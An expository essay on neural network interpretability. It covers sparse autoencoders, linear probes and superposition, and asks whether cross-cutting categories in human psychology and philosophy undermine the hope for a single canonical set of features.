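# Cross-Cutting Categories and the Assumption of One Correct Set of Features in Neural Network Interpretability

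## How do interpretability methods break a model's activity into features?

A wooden spoon belongs to several categories at once. It is a kitchen utensil by function, like a whisk or a ladle, and a tree product by origin, like a pencil or a barrel. It is long and brown with a rounded end, so it looks more like a paddle than a whisk. None of these classifications is a subdivision of another, since some kitchen utensils are made of wood and others of steel, and many wooden objects are not kitchen utensils.

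Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how artificial neural networks arrive at their outputs. Much of the work in the field describes a network's internal activity with a list of features, which are properties that the network is presumed to represent, such as "this text is in French". When a network processes a sentence about the spoon, it is unclear which of the three descriptions the list should contain. Perhaps all three belong there, or perhaps the network encodes something finer from which all three follow, or something that matches none of them. How people sort spoons, what the network encodes, and what a given method returns are different things that are easy to confuse.

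### Activations and directions

A neural network computes in layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new numbers. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. Each of its layers produces one list of numbers, called an activation, for each token (a word or part of a word). The length of the list depends on the network's design. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), for example, studies a layer whose activations contain 512 numbers. Researchers mostly treat such a list as a point in a 512-dimensional space, or as an arrow from the origin to that point.

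The usual illustration of a concept in this space is arithmetic on words. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace it to work from 2013:

king − queen ≈ man − woman

Subtracting the vector for "queen" from the vector for "king" gives roughly the arrow that leads from "woman" to "man". That shared arrow is a direction for gender. If a concept is a direction, adding its arrow to an activation should push the model's behaviour towards the concept, and the projection of an activation onto the arrow (the dot product of the two, if the arrow has length one) should measure how strongly the concept is present. If a layer had a direction for "comes from a tree", the projection would be large for the spoon and the pencil and close to zero for a steel whisk.

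Several concepts can be present together, and then their arrows add up:

x ≈ a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

Here x is the activation, each w is a feature's direction and each a is that feature's strength on this input. The spoon's activation might be 3 times "kitchen utensil" plus 2 times "comes from a tree" plus 1 times "long and thin" (the numbers are invented). The linear representation hypothesis says that models store concepts in this way. Its strong form covers every feature that a network uses, and its weak form covers only some of them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cautions that a feature may be a very complicated function of the text, since only the step from feature strengths to activation has to be linear. It adds that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be.

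### Why single neurons proved a poor unit

The simplest candidate for a meaningful direction is a single neuron, which is one coordinate of the activation. In some layers, the coordinates have a special status because the network applies a nonlinear function to each of them separately. This function is often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Elhage and colleagues call the axes of such a layer a privileged basis. The residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a language model adds its output, has no operation that singles out its axes, so there is no particular reason for a concept to line up with one of them.

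Even where the axes are special, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things that people judge unrelated. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron in their own small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. No short description covers that mixture, and if each neuron counted as a feature, many features would have the same problem.

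One explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, so if a layer represents more than m features, some of their directions must overlap. Reading off one feature then picks up a little of the others, which researchers call interference. Interference does limited damage if features are sparse, meaning that only a few are present on any one input.

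*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the trade-off with three features in a plane, their directions 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is present, with strength t, projecting the activation onto the three directions gives t for that feature and −t/2 for each of the other two. A ReLU turns the negative values into zeros, so the reading is exact even though three features share two dimensions. If all three are present with equal strength, their vectors cancel and the activation is zero, the same as for an input with none of the features.

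Superposition is a natural explanation of polysemantic neurons, but there are others. If two features lie along the two axes of a plane, where each axis represents a neuron, rotating both features' directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features. The directions are still at right angles, so there is no superposition. Bricken and colleagues give another explanation, using a model with one neuron that is either on or off and four equally common inputs, each with its own correct next word. If the neuron fires only on the first input, the model gets that case right but has to guess among three words for the others, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires on the first two inputs, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron with two meanings. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point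 out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models.

### Sparse autoencoders

If the features lie along overlapping directions that nobody knows in advance, a method has to find the directions from the activations alone. The most common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few items in a large stock. Write x for an activation with n numbers, and let the SAE have m latents, where m is usually much larger than n. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on their 512-number activations. In its basic form an SAE has two steps:

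f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

The first line is the encoder. The matrix E has one row per latent. For each latent, the encoder takes the dot product of the latent's row with the activation, adds the latent's offset from b, and sets the result to zero if it is negative. The output is f, a list of m strengths. A latent is active, or "fires", when its strength is above zero.

The second line is the decoder. The matrix D has one column per latent, and each column is a direction in the original n-dimensional space. The decoder multiplies each direction by the strength of its latent, then adds the results and a constant vector c to get the reconstruction, x̂. This is the sum of arrows from before, with learned directions in place of the supposed true ones. The columns together are called the dictionary.

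Training adjusts E, D, b and c so as to make the following quantity small, on average, over a very large collection of activations (8 billion of them in the work of Bricken and colleagues):

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the latents. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. At λ = 0 there is no penalty for using hundreds of latents at a time. If λ is very large, the loss is lowest when every latent is zero and the SAE outputs c for every input.

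Two common measures of sparsity are L0, the number of active latents, and L1, the sum of their strengths. (Strictly, L1 adds up absolute values, but the strengths here are never negative.) For the strengths (3, 0, 0, 2, 0), L0 is 2 and L1 is 5. L0 is the more natural measure of how short a description is. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) lists an SAE with 98,304 latents and an average L0 of about 44, so fewer than one latent in two thousand is active on a typical token.

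The basic SAE nevertheless penalises L1, because training works by following slopes and L0 has none. Lowering the 3 in the example to 2.9 leaves L0 at 2 but reduces L1 to 4.9. Because L1 penalises strength even when the same latents stay active, the strengths come out too low. Halving every strength and doubling the length of every decoder direction would also halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so researchers fix the length of each direction at one. Several newer designs control the number of active latents more directly. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest values for each activation and sets the rest to zero, and a JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent. Barez and colleagues note that the L1 version now serves mainly as a baseline.

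The loss has no term for meaning. A researcher or another language model looks afterwards at the texts on which a latent fires and proposes a description such as "kitchen utensils". *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes accurate, sparse reconstruction from the recovery of a specified underlying structure. Because of this difference, researchers use the word "latent" for something an SAE has learned, and they still have to find out whether it corresponds to a feature of the model.

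### Linear probes

A linear probe starts from the other end, with a property that the researcher has already chosen. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the term and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network: they take a reading and leave the network as it was. For a yes-or-no property the probe is a single formula,

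p = sigmoid(w·x + b)

where the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and p is the estimated probability that the answer is yes. To build a probe for "comes from a tree", a researcher collects the model's activations for, say, a thousand objects, labels each object by hand, and fits w and b so that p is high for the spoon and low for the steel whisk. Good predictions on objects outside the training set mean that the layer carries information about the property in a form that a single direction can pick up. Whether the model makes any use of that information is a further question.

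The same thousand activations can be used to train three probes, one on labels for function, one on labels for origin and one on labels for appearance. Each probe gets its own direction, and fitting one has no effect on the others. In an SAE, by contrast, all the latents contribute to one reconstruction under one sparsity penalty, so what one latent contributes affects what is left for the rest. Probes, however, can only test for properties that someone has already defined. Belinkov (2021) lists this among the method's limits in *Probing Classifiers*, and notes that in practice it restricts the work to existing labelled datasets and to properties that seemed relevant beforehand.

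### Bases, dictionaries and the word "canonical"

A basis of an n-dimensional space is a set of n directions, none of which is a combination of the others. There are infinitely many bases, since rotating one gives another, but each basis gives every activation exactly one set of coordinates.

An overcomplete dictionary has more directions than the space has dimensions, so a point no longer has a unique description. Take a plane with a dictionary of three unit-length directions: east, north and north-east. The point one step east and one step north of the origin can be described as "1 east plus 1 north", as "1.41 north-east", as "0.5 east plus 0.5 north plus 0.71 north-east", or as any of infinitely many other combinations. In an SAE, the sparsity penalty largely determines which description is used. Whether the penalty is based on L0 or L1, it favours "1.41 north-east", which has an L0 of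 1 and an L1 of 1.41, over "1 east plus 1 north", which has 2 for both. Choosing which directions go into the dictionary is therefore separate from choosing which of them to use for a given activation.

Researchers use the word "basis" loosely. Bricken and colleagues write of an "overcomplete linear basis", which is strictly a contradiction in terms, and "one canonical basis" for a model usually means one correct dictionary. The privileged basis, by contrast, is an actual basis made up of the neuron axes. It is privileged because of how the network computes, whether or not the axes mean anything.

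Leask and colleagues call a set of units "canonical" if it is unique, complete and atomic. A set is unique if no other set would do as well, ignoring trivial changes such as reordering the entries. It is complete if it includes everything the layer represents. If the model encodes what the spoon is made of and the list covers only what it is for, the list is incomplete. A set is atomic if its units cannot be divided into smaller ones, so an entry for "wooden kitchen utensil" would fail if it could be split into "wooden" and "kitchen utensil". Atomicity is the hardest of these conditions to define precisely. Every direction is algebraically the sum of two others (north-east is some east plus some north), so the test needs a further standard for what counts as a part, for instance that the parts have clear meanings of their own or that they also appear in many other entries.

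## How do people sort the same things in several ways at once?

Strictly, a sorting is a partition, which puts every object into exactly one group. One partition refines another if each of its groups lies inside a single group of the other. For example, sorting animals by species refines sorting them into mammals, birds and reptiles. Two partitions of the same objects cross-cut if neither refines the other.

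Two partitions cross-cut if the first groups a pair of objects that the second separates, and the second groups a pair that the first separates. Function and origin cross-cut, for example, because sorting by function puts the wooden spoon with the steel whisk and not the pencil, while sorting by origin puts it with the pencil and not the whisk.

### Eight objects and one tree

Here are eight objects with three two-way sortings:

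| Object | Function | Origin | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden spoon | kitchen | tree | long |
| Wooden bowl | kitchen | tree | round |
| Steel whisk | kitchen | ore | long |
| Steel pan lid | kitchen | ore | round |
| Pencil | elsewhere | tree | long |
| Cartwheel | elsewhere | tree | round |
| Nail | elsewhere | ore | long |
| Coin | elsewhere | ore | round |

Every combination occurs once, so knowing an object's function gives no clue to its origin or appearance. Three distinctions describe the whole set.

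A tree has to apply the same distinctions in some order. If function comes first, one split separates the kitchen objects from the rest. Both halves then have to be split by origin, and all four quarters by appearance, which makes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 splits. The split between long and round appears four times, and nothing in the tree marks the four splits as the same distinction. With ten independent two-way distinctions, the tree would need 1,023 splits.

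In this tree "things from a tree" has no branch of its own, because two of its members are in the kitchen half and two are in the other. Someone who learns that wood burns has to record the fact twice, and the fact that round things roll needs four entries. Moving origin to the top gives the wooden objects a branch but breaks up the kitchen objects. Twelve such trees are possible if the order may differ between branches, and the eight objects give no reason to prefer any of them. (Some dictionary methods for neural networks nevertheless arrange their latents in a tree.)

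The definition also covers a mild case that a tree can handle. Suppose one shopper groups apples with pears but keeps beef and pork apart, while another groups beef with pork but keeps apples and pears apart. Neither partition refines the other, yet a tree with a fruit branch and a meat branch can include every group either shopper made. A tree fails only when two groups partly overlap, meaning they share a member and each has a member the other lacks. "Kitchen" and "from a tree" partly overlap because the spoon is in both, the whisk is only in "kitchen", and the pencil is only in "from a tree".

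### Foods by kind and by mealtime

The best-known evidence that people sort the same things in several ways comes from food. *Food for thought* (Ross and Murphy, 1999) reports seven studies of two ways people organise it. Taxonomic categories, such as vegetables and meats, group foods by kind, while script categories, such as breakfast foods and snacks, group them by the situation in which people eat them. In one task, people saw the name of a food, such as "bagel", and listed categories it belonged to. About 50% of their answers were taxonomic and 42% situational, according to the summary in *A probabilistic model of cross-categorization* (Shafto, Kemp and colleagues, 2011).

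When people sorted foods into piles, they relied mainly on kind and less on mealtime. In a similarity-rating task and a speeded priming task, script categories, such as those based on mealtime, were less accessible than taxonomic ones but more accessible than novel categories devised for the occasion. Most foods were good members of one taxonomic category, but some were reasonably good members of several situational ones. Mealtime is therefore not quite a partition, and the strict definition idealises how people sort.

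Different sortings support different inferences. Ross and Murphy found that people could use both sortings to make many kinds of guesses about a food's properties, but that each was more useful for some guesses than for others. Shafto and colleagues give the example of steak, which is high in iron because it is a meat but is often served with wine because it is a dinner food. They also cite a 1994 study by Heit and Rubinstein, in which people relied on taxonomic knowledge to generalise an anatomical property of animals, such as an unusual liver, and on ecological knowledge to generalise a behavioural one, such as travelling in a zigzag.

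People who can sort the same thing in two ways may not use both at once. In *Induction with cross-classified categories*, Murphy and Ross (1999) ran six experiments to test whether people combine a food's categories when they make an inference about it. They found some evidence that people do, but only when the instructions and procedure encouraged it. *What Kind of Food Is an Apple?*, a dissertation on children's food categories, found that four-year-olds could already place a single food in both a taxonomic and a script category.

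How people categorise something can correlate with important behaviour. Marsh, Ungson and Packer (2021), in *Of Pandemics and Zombies*, followed 1,773 people in the United States through six months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Those who likened the pandemic to earlier serious outbreaks reported more distancing and mask-wearing, while those who likened it to seasonal flu reported less. Likening it to a zombie apocalypse predicted stocking up on supplies but not taking extra precautions against infection. The data are correlational, so people's existing attitudes may have shaped both the comparison and the behaviour, although the analysis controlled for political outlook and perceived personal risk.

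### Tree experts and categories made for a goal

In a study published in 1997, Douglas Medin and others gave 24 tree experts from the Chicago area 48 cards, each with the name of a species. Five of the experts were taxonomists working in research and education, nine were landscapers, and ten maintained parks. They had to "put together the trees that go together by nature", in as many piles as they liked. They then merged their piles into larger groups, divided the original piles into smaller ones, and explained their choices. *Tall is typical* (Lynch, Coley and Medin, 2000) describes the procedure.

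Most of the groups that the landscapers, taxonomists and park workers made followed botanical classification or the form of the tree. Landscapers made the most groups that served a goal, such as street trees, shade trees and ornamental trees, while taxonomists made none. The park workers' main group of this sort was "weed trees", which grow fast, have weak wood and need a lot of upkeep.

The procedure limits what these results can show about any one person, because merging and splitting piles always yields a single hierarchy. An expert who knew two cross-cutting sortings had to choose one or mix them. Questions about reasoning are more revealing. In *Inductive Reasoning in Folkbiological Thought*, Coley, Medin and colleagues (1996) told tree experts about two new diseases, one found in white pine and weeping willow, the other in two species of birch, and asked which would probably affect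 more other kinds of tree. The pine and the willow are further apart in a botanical sorting than the two birches, so a disease that attacks both looks more general. Over a set of such problems, taxonomists chose the more diverse pair 86% of the time, landscapers 71% and park workers only 27%.

Almost all the park workers chose the birches in that example. Many argued that birches catch diseases easily and that people plant them everywhere, so the disease would have more chances to spread. They had sorted the trees largely by botany, but they answered this question using what they knew about where trees grow and how diseases spread. Coley and colleagues note that the park workers generally had less formal education than the other experts, so the job may not explain the whole difference.

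They had found a similar contrast with mammals. University of Michigan students chose the more diverse pair on 96% of trials, and Itzaj Maya villagers in Guatemala on 35%. The students had sorted the mammals largely by size. Many of the Itzaj had grouped monkeys with other climbing mammals and set the otter apart because it lives in water. The Itzaj also gave ecological reasons for their answers. One woman thought a disease of rats and mice would spread more easily than one of tapirs and squirrels, because rats and mice are close companions, whereas tapirs and squirrels would probably need something like a bat to infect them.

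Some categories exist only because of a goal. In the 1980s the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou studied categories such as belongings that someone would rescue from a burning house. Medin, Lynch and Solomon (2000) explain in their review, *Are There Kinds of Concepts?*, that the members of these categories need not resemble one another. A goal can also draw attention to a property that people normally ignore. For example, the fact that a basketball floats matters only to someone who needs a float.

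Barsalou also found that goal-derived categories have a different kind of best example. A robin is a good example of a bird because it resembles many other birds. A down jacket is the best example of clothing for snow because it is extremely warm, not because it resembles the average item in the category. He called such an extreme an ideal. Ideals also matter for ordinary categories. When Lynch and colleagues asked the 24 experts and 20 students how good an example of a tree each of the 48 species was, the experts favoured tall trees and rated weedy ones lower, while the students went by familiarity. Similarity to other trees did not determine either group's ratings. The Amur maple, one of the shortest species in the set, came first for the students and 46th for the experts.

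If any goal can create a category, people could sort the same things in a huge number of ways. There are 127 ways to split eight objects into two groups, and 4,140 ways to split them into any number of groups. Yet people who sort the same cards tend to produce only a few of the possible groupings, and a theory of cross-classification has to explain why.

### A model that infers several sortings

Shafto and colleagues proposed that people look for sortings that explain many properties at once. Their model, CrossCat, starts from a table in which each row is an object, each column is a property such as "has lungs" or "hunts", and each cell is yes or no. The model has to infer which properties belong together, how many sortings there are and how many categories each sorting has. It infers the groups of properties and the categories together, because the right categories depend on which properties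 they are supposed to explain, and grouping the properties seems to require the categories.

It does so by assigning a probability to every possible description of the table, in three steps.

The model first groups the properties into views, which the paper calls systems. It assigns the properties one at a time. The i-th property joins a view that already has n properties with probability n/(i − 1 + α), and starts a new view with probability α/(i − 1 + α). A smaller α therefore makes fewer views more likely. Shafto and colleagues set α to 0.5, so the second property joins the first with probability 1/1.5, or two thirds.

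The second step sorts all the objects into categories separately for each view, using the same rule as for properties. A bat can therefore share a category with a dolphin in one view and with an eagle in another.

The third step measures how well the categories fit the table. The fit is good if the objects in a category agree on each property in the view. With the paper's settings, the probability that four objects in a category all have a property is about 0.35, while the probability of a particular pattern in which two have it and two lack it is about 0.015.

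The score of a complete description is the product of the three parts:

P(views, categories | table) ∝ P(views) × P(categories | views) × P(table | views, categories)

The first two factors favour simple descriptions and the last favours accurate ones. The table of household objects shows the trade-off. If it records one property for each sorting, such as "used in the kitchen", "burns" and "rolls", three separate views have a log score of −29.4, while one view that leaves all eight objects in a single group has −23.7. Scores closer to zero are better, so the single group is preferable. If the table has two properties for each sorting, three views score −40.2 and the single group −46.1, which makes the three views about 370 times as probable. In this example, separate sortings improve the score only when each explains more than one property.

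The model by Shafto and colleagues gives a reasonable account of why people settle on a few ways of sorting things, but it leaves out much of what Barsalou studied. Someone who lists what to save from a fire starts from a purpose, and the photographs, the passport and the cat have few other properties in common. Shafto and colleagues acknowledge that their model starts from observed properties and omits the influence of theories and verbal statements.

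To test the model, researchers asked 30 people to sort sets of eight drawings of bugs that varied in six ways, such as tail, antennae and body pattern. After each sort, the experimenter asked whether another would capture new information, and stopped when the participant had no more sorts to offer. One set of bugs contained two clean, independent sortings into three categories each. Another contained one clean and one noisy sorting, and the last contained a single sorting into two categories. In another experiment, 25 students sorted the names of 22 animals and 13 musical instruments using the same procedure.

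The main competitor was a single clustering, which is the same model with every property forced into one view. These are the correlations between each model's predictions and what people did:

| Material and measure | CrossCat | Single clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs with two clean sortings: how often people made each sort | 0.91 | 0.16 |
| Bugs with one clean and one noisy sorting: same measure | 0.70 | −0.06 |
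| Bugs with one sorting: same measure | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Animals: how often people put each pair together | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Instruments: how often people put each pair together | 0.86 | 0.83 |

For the bugs with two clean sortings, the best single clustering puts all eight in one category, because it has to explain every property together and each pattern makes the other harder to detect. People had no trouble finding both sortings. For the animals, CrossCat returned familiar classes, such as mammals and birds, in one view and a roughly ecological sorting in another, with separate groups for prey and for predators on land, in water and in the air. A third view collected noisy or uninformative properties, such as "is large".

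The correlations for the bugs are weaker evidence than they look, because they cover only the few sorts that people made most often. The instructions also told participants that foods can be sorted by kind or by mealtime, and the experimenter kept asking for more sorts. The experiments therefore show that people can find cross-cutting categories when asked, but not that they would do so unprompted. Even so, participants could not have learned from the instructions which sorts to make. Two thirds of them also produced the expected single sorting when the bugs contained only one.

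For the bugs with two clean sortings, the single clustering predicted how often people would put each pair together as well as CrossCat did, with a correlation of 0.91 for both. But it represented neither of the sortings people had made. A model can therefore match the average similarities between objects even when its categories are wrong.

The evidence that people use several sortings rather than one is stronger than the evidence that they find them the way CrossCat does. Shafto and colleagues tried a model that first picks out a set of similar properties and then sorts the objects by those alone. It did badly on the bugs with several sortings but nearly matched CrossCat's correlations on the animals (0.70) and the instruments (0.85). CrossCat also assigns each property to exactly one view, a restriction its designers regard as wrong. "Has blubber", for example, depends on both being a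 mammal and living in water, so it needs both a taxonomic and an ecological view.

### Do genuine kinds cross-cut?

Shafto and colleagues suggest that "nature is composed of many different sets of joints". The phrase recalls Plato's image of good classification as carving nature at its joints, but it implies that there is more than one correct way to carve, which philosophers have long disputed. Philosophers call groupings "natural kinds" if they reflect the structure of the world and not merely the interests of the person sorting. Cross-cutting human categories are compatible with a single correct hierarchy of natural kinds, since many human categories might not be natural kinds.

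The hierarchy thesis says that if two natural kinds share a member, one kind contains the other. Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, defended a version of this around 1990 as a "no-overlap principle" for the terms that name kinds, and Ian Hacking soon developed it into a more formal account of scientific taxonomies. Kuhn's examples were that no dog is also a cat and no gold ring is also a silver ring. He argued that people have expectations about the members of a kind, so a creature that was both a dog and a cat would raise conflicting expectations. Speakers who met one would have to rebuild part of their taxonomy rather than just add a word, much as zoologists had to make room for an egg-laying mammal when they met the platypus.

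Biological descent is probably the best case for the thesis. When one lineage splits into two and each of these splits again, the descendants form groups within groups. The tree records what happened, regardless of who draws it or why. (Hybrids and genes that pass between species complicate this pattern, especially for bacteria.) A defender of the thesis can also dismiss most of the cross-cutting categories in the psychological experiments, because categories like "street tree" and "breakfast food" reflect what people want from trees and foods, and nobody expects a science to be built around them.

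John Dupré rejects the idea that one set of groupings has this special standing. His "promiscuous realism" holds that living things have many real similarities and differences, and that different legitimate interests pick out different ones. His best-known example is the lily family, which then included onions and garlic. A cook has no reason to group garlic with lilies, and the cook's category also tracks real properties, such as flavour. Botanists have since moved onions and garlic to another family, but this does not affect the argument. Gnoli (2025), in *Is an all-purpose classification possible?*, describes a similar view from an influential school of library and information science, which holds that every classification reflects some perspective and purpose. One of his examples is that a botanist classes both rice and bamboo as grasses, but a cook or a builder would have little reason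 to group them together.

Muhammad Ali Khalidi argues that different branches of science classify the same things in cross-cutting ways, and that each way supports explanations and predictions. This is harder to dismiss than the examples of cooks and builders, who are not trying to describe nature. *Explaining Expert Categorisation*, a philosophy article, expresses the hope that scientific experts will reveal the classifications that cut nature at its joints. Parasites are one example of a cross-cutting category. Tapeworms, fleas and mistletoe are only distantly related, but a biologist who knows that something is a parasite can expect it to depend on a host and to have adaptations for getting at the host's resources. Fleas are both insects and parasites, but many insects are not parasites, and many parasites are not insects.

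Someone who accepts the hierarchy thesis can answer that "parasite", like "predator", names a role an organism plays, while "insect" names a kind of organism. That distinction needs support independent of the thesis. If the only reason for calling "parasite" a role is that it overlaps with "insect", no example could count against the claim that kinds do not overlap.

Atomic nuclei make this defence harder to maintain, because both sortings concern what a nucleus consists of. Carbon-14 has six protons and eight neutrons. Sorting by number of protons groups it with carbon-12, which explains why the two behave almost identically in chemical reactions. Sorting by total number of protons and neutrons groups it with nitrogen-14, which has seven of each. This second grouping matters in nuclear physics because ordinary beta decay changes a neutron into a proton, or the reverse, without changing the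 total. Carbon-14 decays into nitrogen-14 in this way. Neither sorting subdivides the other's groups, and it is hard to see why either would be less natural.

A chemist has to group nuclei by proton number to explain why carbon-12 and carbon-14 react alike. This is still true if a defender counts only the exact combination of protons and neutrons as a natural kind. Both sortings follow from a list of those combinations, just as all three sortings of the household objects follow from the list of eight, but the list of nuclei has no entry for "carbon".

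## Why would cross-cutting categories be a problem for a single list of features?

Someone listing the features of a neural network faces the same choice as someone listing atomic nuclei. The list could contain the finest combinations, the broader groupings that people reason with, or both. If there is a canonical set of features, only one of these lists is correct. Few researchers have said outright that a canonical set exists, but several influential papers contain definitions, conjectures and plans that make most sense if it does.

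### How the hope for one correct set arose

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature. The broadest counts any function of the input. They disliked it because "cat" and "car" seemed to be features, but "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" seemed to be mixtures of them. Another counts only properties that people can understand, which would exclude a chemical structure that a protein-folding program had discovered but chemists did not yet understand. They adopted a third, which defines a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron. They admitted that this definition was slightly circular and said they were not very attached to it.

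This definition only works if large networks dedicate neurons to the same properties. It doesn't specify whether a wooden spoon would activate a neuron for "kitchen utensil", one for "wooden kitchen utensil", or both. If this varied between large networks, neither property would count as a feature.

Elhage and colleagues also described sparse features in superposition as the "ground truth" of their toy models, not just a useful description of them. This was reasonable because they had generated the training data from features they chose themselves. Researchers studying a language model have no such list of known features to check their findings against.

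A year later, Bricken and colleagues noticed that larger dictionaries replaced broad latents with narrower ones. They conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an "idealized set of features". In their picture, a network has many similar "true features" close together, and a small dictionary summarizes them more coarsely. They took no position on whether networks are really composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description. They also noted that some features might be curved surfaces that no finite set of directions describes uniquely, in which case there may be no correct number of features.

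By July 2024, Anthropic had an SAE with 13 million latents. In *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah argued that the true number of features was at least a hundred times higher. The SAE had latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but the language model, Claude, had also learned about small coffee shops and street intersections, and each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places. Olah compared the missing features to dark matter and the SAE to a telescope that shows only the brightest stars.

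The estimate assumes that the network has a separate feature for each thing it knows about. The network could instead represent a coffee shop by combining features for "café", a street and a neighbourhood, in which case the shop would not need its own feature. In another note in the same update, Olah points out that if a feature has several dimensions, every direction within it has a meaning and none is privileged, so counting each direction as a feature would give infinitely many.

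The practical reason for wanting a full list is safety. Testing a model's behaviour covers only the inputs that someone tries. Elhage and colleagues hoped that researchers who could "identify and enumerate over all features" might be able to say that a model will never deliberately deceive anyone. Olah (2023) returned to this plan in *Interpretability Dreams* and called it vague and highly speculative.

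The plan needs a complete list of features, since a missing one might be dangerous. Each feature must also keep its meaning whatever else is active, because otherwise checking the features one by one would reveal little. If two different lists were both complete and readable, a safety team could check either, so the plan does not require a single canonical set.

### Evidence that networks converge

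If separate networks learn the same features, those features are less likely to be accidents of one training run. Bricken and colleagues trained two one-layer language models from different random starts, trained an SAE on each, and matched each latent to its closest counterpart in the other model. The median correlation between a latent's activity and its counterpart's was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Some latents also resembled units already found in other models, such as a French detector found by other researchers and a hexadecimal detector from the group's earlier work.

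This is evidence that SAEs find something reproducible, but it falls well short of showing that they find one shared list. The two models had the same design and training data, which Bricken and colleagues call the most minimal version of universality. Several latents in one model can also have the same closest match in the other. Where the match was poor, the two SAEs may have divided the same information into latents differently.

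In 2024, Minyoung Huh and others made a bolder claim, the Platonic representation hypothesis, that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak form of universality, in which networks arrive at similar algorithms, from a strong form, in which their internal representations also converge. Only the strong form would be much evidence for a canonical set of features, and they consider it less well supported than the weak form. The evidence for the strong form comes mostly from measures of overall similarity between representations, and recent studies have found those results fragile.

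Even if similarity were robust, it would not determine the list of features. Suppose a network places the eight household objects from the earlier table at the corners of a cube, with one edge direction for function, one for origin and one for appearance. If a second network does the same, the similarities between objects will match exactly across the two networks. A researcher could still describe either cube with three distinctions or with eight separate objects, because the distances between the corners are the same under both descriptions. Similarly, in the experiment with drawings of bugs, a single clustering predicted which bugs people would put together but contained neither of their sortings.

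John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason, independent of neural networks, to expect convergence. His example is a gas in a container. Collisions soon erase almost all information about the individual molecules, so anyone, human or alien, who wants to predict the gas a little later can use only its energy, volume and number of particles.

Wentworth makes the idea precise with two conditions on a summary of a system. The parts of the system must be roughly independent once the summary is known, and any one part must be enough to work out the summary. If the system is several long runs of tosses of one coin, the coin's bias meets both conditions. Once the bias is known, one run gives no further information about another, and any single run is enough to estimate the bias. Wentworth has shown that observers with different models of the same data can translate such summaries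 into each other's terms. The theorem does not establish how often the world contains such summaries, and whether "kitchen utensil" is one remains an open question.

The gas example also depends on the level of description. Someone studying how a voice travels through the same gas needs the pressure at each point, which the three totals leave out. Olah's hope for universality has the same complication. Olah writes that, in the strongest form of universality, one could imagine a "periodic table of visual features" that holds across models. The actual periodic table puts carbon-12 and carbon-14 in one box, which suits chemistry, but a physicist who studies radioactive decay has to separate them.

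Shared data may explain much of the convergence too. The networks that researchers compare have mostly learned from photographs and text produced by people. Edge detectors recur in vision networks, but they are close to the most efficient way of encoding a small patch of an image, so their recurrence is weak evidence that networks also share categories such as "dog". The source of the agreement may not matter to someone who studies today's models, because a list of features that held across all of them would be useful either way. But human writing contains cross-cutting categories. Recipes group foods by meal and nutrition guides group them by kind, so networks trained on such texts could well converge on several taxonomies at once.

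### Smith's objections

The most direct criticism of the hope for one correct set is *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), an essay by Lewis Smith, who was then working on SAEs at Google DeepMind. Smith accepts the weak linear representation hypothesis, that some or many features are represented as directions, but doubts the strong one, that all or nearly all are. Finding more such directions supports the weak version but adds little support for the strong one. Smith later conceded that even the weak version, as worded in the essay, might go slightly beyond the evidence, which shows that researchers can often find such directions.

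Smith separately identifies the assumption of monosemanticity, that each direction has one meaning a person can understand in isolation. A network could satisfy the strong hypothesis without it. One direction might count how many times the network has repeated some internal step. The count would have a definite role but correspond to nothing in the text, and a researcher who looked only at the texts that activate the direction would probably not recognise it. Only the two assumptions together imply that a large enough catalogue of readable features describes the whole model.

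Smith's main example of the trouble with "one meaning" is the concept "dog", which looks simple but could also be a compound of all the breeds. It is unclear whether "greyhound" is simpler than "dog", or whether a network should represent them as separate features or as variations of one feature.

A concept can be divided in two senses. "Dog" can be divided into narrower groups of animals, such as greyhounds and poodles. "Greyhound" can be divided into the broader properties it combines, which are "dog", "slender" and "fast". "Greyhound" is therefore closer to atomic in the first sense, while "dog" is closer in the second. Choosing a canonical set requires a reason to prefer one sense, and saying that its features must be atomic doesn't provide one.

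Breeds nest inside "dog", but other categories cut across breed. Dogs also divide by job into guide dogs, sheepdogs and pets, or by age into puppies and adults. Only some Labradors are guide dogs, and other breeds do that job too, so dividing by breed gives different smallest groups from dividing by job. Even the first sense therefore gives several answers.

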